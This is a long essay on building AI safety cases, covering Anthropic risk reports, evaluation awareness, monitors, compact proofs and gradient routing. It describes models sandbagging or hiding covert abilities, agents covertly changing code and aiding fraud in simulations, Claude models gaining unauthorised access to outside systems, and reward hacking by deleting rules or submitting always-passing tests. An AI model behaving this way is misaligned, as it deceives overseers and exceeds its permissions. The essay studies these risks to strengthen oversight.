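The evidence was almost entirely behavioural. One evaluation gave Opus 4 a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. When the model could write out its reasoning at length, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The audit of its goals used well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of conversation with people. But Anthropic (2025) did not use mechanistic interpretability, or any other method of looking inside the model, "in any significant way".

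A case like this doesn't require examining the model's internals because it depends mostly on what the model can't do. If Opus 4 usually fails at long tasks, it will probably fail at long and secret ones, whatever mechanisms it contains. Anthropic also had earlier models of similar design to compare it with. Without them, the company would have hoped to rely somewhat more on evidence from the model's internals to rule out that it was hiding its abilities. Arguments from inability weaken as models improve. Bowman reports that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

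As evidence that the audit could detect bad goals, Anthropic cited two exercises in which its methods had caught model organisms with subtle misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an audit that caught only 22% of such models would still catch both about one time in twenty. Anthropic would need 29 catches in a row to show, with the same 95% confidence, that the audit catches at least nine in ten, and even that result would apply only to models like the ones it had trained.

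Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report of this kind every three to six months, with evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, its safeguards, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The policy requires capability and alignment evaluations, and other evidence "as appropriate", so a report without any evidence from the model's internals would comply. Anthropic does plan to make interpretability a meaningful part of its alignment assessments, and lists this among its measures for models that could automate AI research. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers such a model and the public version omits information needed to judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company briefs on its risk reports, requests one.

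The risk estimates have risen since the pilot. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm to low.

### An argument from not having seen anything

The August 2026 report has the most explicit structure so far. As the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains, Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies together the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

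| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Fraction that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, over a wide range of inputs | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular contexts only | Low in combination with the expected harm | (Combined with the probability) | Low |

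Most of these ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them. If a model lacks this ability, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that the model isn't severely misaligned.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before any tests we put the chance of severe misalignment at 5%, and that the tests never give a false alarm. If they would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model is good enough at hiding that they would expose it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%. The test results are identical in both cases, so we need to know what the model can hide to decide which number to believe.

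In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thinks the claim is probably true for now. But the evidence for it is that the models do badly in evaluations of skills such as reasoning without writing it down and disguising their actions, and a model with strong covert abilities might do badly on purpose.

Mowshowitz also quotes the report's definition of misalignment, which is unusual because it applies to individual computations inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. That understanding may require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. A computation can be misaligned even if the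 output looks innocent. Anthropic therefore defines the danger by the model's inner workings, while most of its argument that the danger is absent relies on behaviour. This is not inconsistent, since doctors also infer diseases from symptoms, but it works only if the misalignment shows up in behaviour.

The report's argument about safeguards has a similar weak point. Anthropic reasons that a model would need repeated attempts to cause serious harm, that many of these would be visible to monitors, and that at least one would probably be detected and dealt with. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten attempts, it will catch at least one 97% of the time. But if it can't recognise this sort of attempt at all, ten attempts are no more likely to be caught than one. Understanding how the monitored signal arises could help show which case applies.

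### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it affects everything a developer infers from behaviour. Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test is weak evidence about how the model will behave in real use, which is what the safety case covers.

In the pilot report, Anthropic found that in about 5% of an automated auditor's conversations with Opus 4, the text showed clear signs that the model knew it was being tested. The model behaved much the same in these conversations as in the others, which gave Anthropic slight additional assurance. The assurance should be only slight, because a model with nothing to hide would have no reason to behave differently, and one with something to hide might also behave well in the other 95% if it had recognised those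 tests without saying so.

The figure has since gone up for at least some models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed the report, disagreed mainly about how sensitive that assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

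By August, Anthropic held that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. That is the right case to consider, because the assessment is meant to detect such a model. We can learn little about that case from an average over models that turned out to be harmless.

Bad behaviour in a test is ambiguous too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. A model might do this because it has bad tendencies, or because the scenario looked like fiction and it played along. A developer choosing between these explanations would want to know whether the model had represented the situation as real.

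Examining a model's internals can help here without anyone having to explain the whole network. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations for awareness of being tested that the model had not put into words. Anthropic then suppressed those representations to see whether the behaviour changed. Researchers can do this with opaque parts because they need to know which activations represent being in a test and how to suppress them, but not how the model produces them.

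Suppose that a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, and that researchers then suppress the representation and run the tests again. If the model now misbehaves in 30, either the original result was misleading or the suppression damaged the model. The researchers could check for damage by suppressing unrelated features of similar strength. If the model still misbehaves in none, awareness may never have affected its behaviour, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing, or another part of the model may have taken over. The experiment is therefore better at discrediting a clean result than at confirming one. But it can find a fault in behavioural evidence that further behavioural tests might miss, and this may be the most useful thing that partial knowledge of internals can do for a safety case at present. In the pilot report, Anthropic expected such tools to offer "firmer assurances"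 against this risk.

Evaluation awareness can also distort evidence from internals. If a mechanism operates only when a model classifies its input as real use, its features will be inactive throughout the tests. A sparse autoencoder trained on activations from those tests won't contain the features, and a monitor built from it won't cover them. The weights are the same in tests and in real use, so a developer who could read a dangerous mechanism directly from them wouldn't have to trigger it first. Parameter decomposition works on the weights, but the version described earlier still uses activations on sample inputs to determine which pieces belong together and when each one matters.

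### Nothing found in what was searched

What a safety case contains therefore depends on how its authors describe a search that found nothing. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability. Researchers can reduce that risk by stating what they searched and reporting that they found nothing, without claiming that nothing is there.

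A single percentage usually won't be enough for a safety case. Someone who had looked for deception in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, for example, could say how many features they had examined and on which prompts. They would have to mention the error nodes and the frozen attention as places they couldn't search. They should also report how often the same search finds mechanisms that someone else has planted, because a search can cover every feature on a million prompts and still fail if the researchers wouldn't recognise a deceptive feature.

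In the summer of 2026, incomplete coverage caused Anthropic to miss a security incident, though the gap was in transcripts rather than features. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, it described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent had missed some. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found the missing transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. This discovery was consistent with the statement that there were three incidents in the scanned transcripts, but it would have contradicted a claim that there had been only three in total.

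But the more careful wording, "We found no mechanism for sabotage in the parts we searched", doesn't imply that the model won't commit sabotage. To reach that conclusion, a developer also has to deal with the parts that nobody searched. The developer could restrict what the model can do, so that those parts can't cause a catastrophe whatever they contain, or prove a limit on their effect that holds for every input.

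## What can be proved about a network while one part stays unopened?

A limit that holds for every input needs a proof unless someone can test every input. Researchers have written such proofs for small networks, and how much they could prove depended heavily on which parts they had opened.

### A guarantee that survives a wrong explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. They write a verifier, a program that computes a number from the weights, and prove separately that this number can't exceed the true accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, make the explanation a second input. If θ stands for the weights and π for the explanation, the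 verifier V must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy of θ

for every π, including false ones. The verifier can use the explanation as a hint about which regularities to look for, but it has to check them in the weights. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A guarantee from a sound verifier can't fail because the explanation was wrong, since a mistake in the explanation can make the guarantee weaker but not false.

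Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero, which is a true lower bound on accuracy but a useless one. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is usually far too slow. A good explanation lets a verifier return a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. The proof is a record of that computation, so less computation means a more compact proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four methods of explaining networks and thought compact proofs were promising because they take many explanatory virtues into account.

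When the explanation leaves out part of the network, the verifier replaces that part's output with whatever would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. This follows the same standard as the earlier rule for closed boxes, that a claim must be true for every mechanism that fits the known facts.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

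The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the numbers are 3, 5, 9 and 10, for example, the 10 gets about 77% of the attention and the 9 gets most of the rest.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The table gives the averages for four of them. Its last column shows unexplained dimensionality, their term for the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely if the explanation's assumptions were correct.

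| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Separate three paths and check each by brute force | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use what the paths do inside | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof uses a partial decomposition of the network into three opaque paths. One determines where the head attends, another determines what it copies, and the third bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three distinct numbers from the original sequence, it must also be right on the original. The verifier can therefore check far fewer cases without knowing how any path works inside. Using knowledge of how the paths combine reduced the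 computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

The refinement missing from the last row shows how a small piece of understanding can improve a guarantee without extra computation. Suppose two contributions to a score depend on the same number. They are 0 and 10 when the number is small, and 10 and 0 when it is large, so the total is always 10. A verifier that minimizes each contribution separately and adds the results returns 0, because it ignores the fact that the number can't be both small and large. If it first moves the average effect of the number from one contribution to the other, it returns 10.

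The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. In one family of proofs, the same amount of computation gave higher guarantees for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple description.

The main obstacle was error that has no known structure. Gross and colleagues could replace the matrix that controls attention with a very simple one and introduce only a small error. But that matrix is a product of several others. When they simplified each of those separately to save more computation, they had to assume that the errors could combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

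Suppose a score contains a hundred errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If the network scores the right answer 0.5 higher than the alternatives, it will almost certainly be right in the first case, but a verifier that can't rule out the second case can't count that answer as correct. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, researchers could understand everything in a network that can be understood and still be unable to prove much about it.

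### Clock arithmetic with a closed box

The attention-only network had no MLP, which is usually the hardest part to explain. Researchers have studied MLPs most closely in networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of p = 59, 0 follows 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Neel Nanda and colleagues explained most of such a network in 2023. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then studied a variant in which attention is constant, and found that it works roughly as follows:

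1. It represents each of the two numbers, a and b, as a point on a circle, at angles ka and kb. Here k is a whole number, called the frequency, times 2π/59.
2. It averages the two points. The average lies along the direction k(a + b)/2, at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b.
3. The MLP doubles the angle to k(a + b).
4. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

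The network does this for several frequencies at once. For 40 + 30, the right answer, 11, gets a score of 1 at frequency 12, but 16 gets 0.99. At frequency 18, 16 gets −0.99, so the two frequencies together easily separate 11 from 16.

Step 3 was a black box. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle.

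With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers. Running an MLP with 512 neurons and 128 inputs on all of them takes about 228 million multiplications for its first matrix, which a laptop can do in less than a second. If we only want to know whether the network adds correctly, we can therefore test every pair and don't need to know how the MLP doubles an angle. But a network that added ten numbers instead of two would have about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many for this method to be practical.

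### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues opened the MLP. They found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own angle φ, called its phase. The phase with which the neuron affects the output is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside a factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency, the neuron adds

w · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and w is a weight. We can picture this as the area of a rectangle with width w. Its height is the value at φ of the curve given by the other two factors. The neurons' phases are spread around the circle, so adding up their rectangles approximates the area under the curve. The exact area is

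∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score in step 4, multiplied by ⅔.

The identity can be proved in a few steps, starting with the substitution θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, leaving θ between −π/2 and π/2. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. This leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ, which is ⅔.

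A modest number of neurons is enough. If the correct score is ⅔ (0.667), eight evenly spaced rectangles give 0.785, sixteen give 0.693 and thirty-two give 0.673, as long as one rectangle is centred on the peak of the curve.

This explanation lets a verifier bound the MLP's error without trying any inputs. The slope of the curve with respect to φ stays between −2 and 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the verifier can work out from a rectangle's position and width how far its area could be from the area under that part of the curve. The sum of these bounds, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly 2φ, bounds the error for every input. Checking the MLP by brute force takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of parameters, while the new method takes time proportional to the number of parameters alone. For a 512 by 128 weight matrix and 3,481 inputs,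 brute force takes 228 million steps and the new method takes roughly 70,000.

The table shows the results for the network's four main frequencies, as a share of the average size of the exact integral.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

An error limit below 100% is informative, because guessing that the MLP's output is zero would already give an error of 100%. But these limits are ten or more times the actual error, and they leave out several smaller terms, such as the information that bypasses the MLP. To prove that the whole network adds correctly, researchers would have to combine limits on all these terms, as engineers combine guarantees in assume-guarantee contracts. Yip and colleagues leave that to future work. For now, a better way to get a guarantee about this network is to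 run it on all 3,481 input pairs without analyzing the MLP.

When Yip and colleagues opened the MLP, they found something the earlier description had missed. The signal at a given frequency almost vanishes for some pairs. At frequency 12, for example, 40 + 13 produces less than 3% of the maximum signal. In theory, the network should be weak on such pairs. But most neurons also respond faintly to twice their main frequency, and this response supports the right answer just when the main signal fails. An engineer who trusted the four-step description might have removed these faint responses as noise.

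The explanation also didn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. Two later papers by other researchers, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), prove that networks with idealised wave-shaped weights and random phases add correctly if they have enough neurons. These theorems make the explanation more plausible, but they guarantee nothing about the weights of a particular trained network.

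### What an unopened part leaves free

Yip and colleagues argue that an unopened MLP leaves an explanation with many free parameters, meaning values that the explanation doesn't determine. They give the example of multiplying ten 100-by-100 matrices, which produces a single matrix of the same size, so 10,000 numbers describe the whole product. If a ReLU follows each multiplication, the matrices can no longer be combined into one, and we may need all 100,000 numbers. They argue that this freedom gives an attacker many ways to disturb a network, and that it makes both guaranteeing worst-case behavior and detecting anomalies harder.

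The shop's refund planner illustrates the effect on anomaly detection. Suppose we know only how the planner responded to a million records. If it approves a refund for another record, we can't tell whether it followed its usual rule or a hidden trigger. If we knew that it normally compares the date with a limit, we could check whether that comparison produced the decision.

Free parameters weaken guarantees about every input when there are too many inputs to try and nothing else limits what the unopened part can do. They don't weaken every guarantee, for the same reasons that the shop could sometimes leave its planner closed.

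*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) examines how many examples we need to be certain that a learned circuit computes the intended function. For some functions, a few examples are enough as long as the circuit has no spare capacity. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that adding a single gate can make the number of examples grow exponentially with the size of the input, and they prove a similar result for transformers that are only slightly larger than necessary.

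Accepting a few mistakes doesn't help much. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that the number of examples needed can stay exponential even if the number of mistakes allowed grows polynomially with the size of the input. Allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes is easier, but with 100 yes-or-no inputs, even 1% of all cases could mean more than 10²⁸ failures. These theorems apply only to people who judge a circuit by its examples alone, and not to someone who can also read the weights, so they are a strong reason to open parts where possible.

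The warning about free parameters should apply even more strongly to large language models, which have many more parameters and inputs than these small networks. There is much less evidence that opening their parts would lead to strong guarantees. The modular addition network had an exactly defined task and neurons that followed a known formula, yet the proof still took a lot of mathematical work by hand and produced only a loose bound on one component. Yip and colleagues say the approach won't be practical until researchers can automate it.

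### Three explanations of the same kind of network

Another series of studies shows how easily a careful explanation can leave something out. The networks in these studies learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which continues this work, describes the usual task, in which the network receives two permutations of five objects and must predict the single permutation equivalent to applying both. Five objects have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 pairs, so testing every pair is again easy.

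Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda gave the first explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Permutations can be represented as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network converts its inputs into such matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer. In one network, the matrices explained 99.9% of the variation in the input weights but only 59% of the variation in the output scores. Wu and colleagues considered the explanation incomplete because it left the ReLUs' computation as a black box.

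Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but concluded instead that each neuron sorts permutations into sets called cosets. A typical neuron might stay inactive when the combined permutation moves the second object to the fourth place, and otherwise raise the scores of permutations that move the second object somewhere else. Many neurons together can single out the right answer.

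Ayonrinde and Jaburi used these two conflicting explanations to motivate their list of virtues. Wu and colleagues found that both described real properties of the neurons, but neither explained how the neurons work together. The coset explanation, for example, fits many different sets of weights, some of which would produce wrong answers. In the XOR networks described earlier, many explanations passed every test, whereas here each explanation was part of a more complete one.

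In Wu and colleagues' own explanation, each permutation rearranges a small set of points in space. For five objects, the simplest set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has one neuron for each ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. Another version of the circuit has the same number of dimensions but uses ten points and needs 100 neurons, which explains why networks learn it less often.

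Because of this symmetry, an idealised network built to match the explanation scores the right answer higher by the same margin for every pair of permutations, so one run is enough to measure it. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 4, the real network must also be right.

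Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and gave each one to three verifiers.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks actually worked differently from the proposed explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points and may have been approximating an integral, as the addition network does. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the difference.

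Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with experiments that intervened on the network, but these had not exposed the gaps either. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true, and the results again appeared to support it. They conclude that such interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. With proofs, a high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a guarantee of zero may only mean that the verifier's estimate was too pessimistic. The zero for the coset explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation was worthless.

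### How large a network have the proofs reached?

Proofs about whole networks have not scaled much since then. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and circuits with provable guarantees still work only on small models. More recent studies have handled larger networks by proving less about them.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) removes the need to write a new proof by hand for each network. It uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful limits within single MLP layers but none for the full model. Errors compound here too, because the verifier must assume that each layer amplifies the errors of earlier layers as much as possible.

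Experiments rarely prove that part of a network is irrelevant. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this by joining a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network and giving it to an automatic verification tool. The tool can prove that the outputs of the network and the circuit stay within a chosen distance of each other for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a picture. It can also prove that the circuit's output on chosen inputs hardly changes when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could take in that region. By contrast, circuits found by the usual method of sampling could disagree with the network after even tiny changes to the input. Safety arguments often need proof that a part doesn't matter, but so far this method has provided it only for small vision models and limited sets of inputs.

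*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to certify that an attention head will keep attending most to the same token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. In GPT-2 Small, the results differed greatly between two heads that earlier researchers had given the same role, detecting repeated names. One passed on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. In GPT-2 Medium, the largest network in this group of studies at 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%.

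These certificates cover much less than you might expect from the size of the network. The largest changes Zhang and colleagues considered were about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a sentence doesn't contain any other sentence. For layers after the first, they estimated one error term from samples and added a safety margin, which is weaker than a proof.

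Proofs about a network can be hard to produce even when every part is readable. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines networks that researchers can convert into ordinary code. For one counting task, an automatic solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs with a total length of seven. At length eight it hadn't finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on every input instead. Two other programs had more than 2,000 lines each, and the researchers could use the code to explain particular errors but not to recover the full algorithm.

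*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) points out that the available guarantees for large language models concern filters around the model, statistics over a range of prompts, or records of what the model did. None limits the worst that the network itself could compute. A filter can still support a strong claim, as the £500 cap does, if nothing can get past it and someone can define exactly what it must block.

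Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with careful estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a study from the Alignment Research Center, takes a step in this direction with a method that calculates a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. For wide MLPs with random weights, the method was much more efficient than sampling. If researchers could extend it to trained language models, they might be able to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. The estimate would depend on which inputs they expected the model to receive, so it wouldn't protect against someone who searched for inputs that cause failures.

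## Do predictions and interventions based on unopened parts hold up?

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do, so engineers delete, edit and monitor parts of models when they know where a part is or what it does, but not how it works. Experiments can measure how often this succeeds if they include a comparison with a method that uses no knowledge of the parts, such as leaving dangerous text out of the training data, deleting random features or asking the model.

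The best results so far come from experiments in which researchers chose the part's location before training, so they didn't have to find it.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge will go

A network learns by small corrections. For each piece of text, the training procedure calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these corrections, depending on the text. In the simplest version, each weight wᵢ follows the rule

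wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where L is the error on text x, η sets the size of the step, and mᵢ(x) is 1 if this text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Engineers who want a model without virology would let virology texts change only a reserved set of weights, then set those weights to zero after training. They would know what the reserved weights had learned from, but not how the weights stored it.

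Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology articles changed only the weights in these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

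After deleting the reserved weights, they retrained the model on text that was half biology. They measured how much biology text it needed before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model, and compared that amount with what was needed by models that had lost their biology knowledge in other ways.

| How the model lost its biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
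| No biology articles in training | 85 million tokens |
| No biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need roughly two thirds of that amount to restore the knowledge. By this measure, the knowledge had been removed, not just suppressed. Reaching the same general performance took about 5–6% more computation.

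Routing also works when some of the text is unlabelled. In a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, so training on that text could change any weight. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. This is probably because, once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights.

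Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate removable module for each of several subjects. A developer could keep the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else. The researchers scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run that an ordinary model needs to predict the same kind of text equally well. The table gives the results for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four topics in removable modules. The last column shows the ratio after brief retraining on 128 extracts from each deleted topic.

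| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Leaving the topic out of training | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting the module worked about as well as never training the model on the topic. Deletion gave a ratio of 0.77, and a model trained without stories about aliens gets almost the same ratio because it still learns English from the other stories. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the topic knowledge remained. However, retraining reversed nearly all of the unlearning.

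The researchers repeated the test at a more realistic scale with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deletion's results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deletion removed knowledge more thoroughly in the larger models. However, the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. When only half the training data had labels, deletion brought the removed subjects down to 0.60, while filtering brought them down only to 0.85.

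When every label was correct, Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a model without the four subjects and then adding a small adapter for each. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task, and they don't know how later training would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same work, adds that the company has not used the method in any production model, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. An attacker can also paste the missing information into the prompt, so Shilov and colleagues regard removal as one layer of defence among several.

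### Deleting a bad habit

Researchers can route behaviour as well as knowledge. Models often learn by trial and error, with a program that rewards successful attempts. If the program has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor catches, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

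Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number and submit the test that checked its answer. It could cheat by submitting a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these tricks.

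The researchers added two sets of new neurons to every MLP layer. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged could change only the "forget" set, while training on all other attempts changed both. The model also practised with the forget set switched off, on separate programming problems where it couldn't cheat. At the end, they deleted the forget set.

- With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using the first trick but deleted the rule about numbers in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating at all.
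- With both sets trained on everything and one of them deleted afterwards, the model cheated in about 22% of attempts.
- With routing, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. After it, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

The comparison without routing rules out the possibility that deleting any set of new neurons would have worked. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether deletion removes tricks the monitor can't detect, since these never became common during the routed training. The model already had an easy way to cheat, so training didn't push it toward another.

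In a test with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the hidden cheating was present from the start. Half of the recorded training examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so on none of 99 tasks. A model whose training data contained no cheating did so on about 30%, and one trained without routing on 80%. Without such a prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and the advantage of routing was unclear. The researchers trained only one model for each method.

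Ward and colleagues can't say why routing works, which makes its failures harder to predict. The forget set may absorb what the model learns from unlabelled cheating, or it may make cheating so likely that the other neurons have little left to learn. They have only weak evidence for either explanation. They expect deletion to fail when what the forget set learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating, but nobody can yet tell in advance when that will happen. Useful skills can also end up in the forget set, and deleting it removes them too.

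### Does finding a fact tell us where to edit it?

Most models already exist, so engineers who want to change them have to find the relevant part first. The classic test of whether finding it helps is from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

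1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how much of the lost probability returns. If most of it does, those layers carry the fact.

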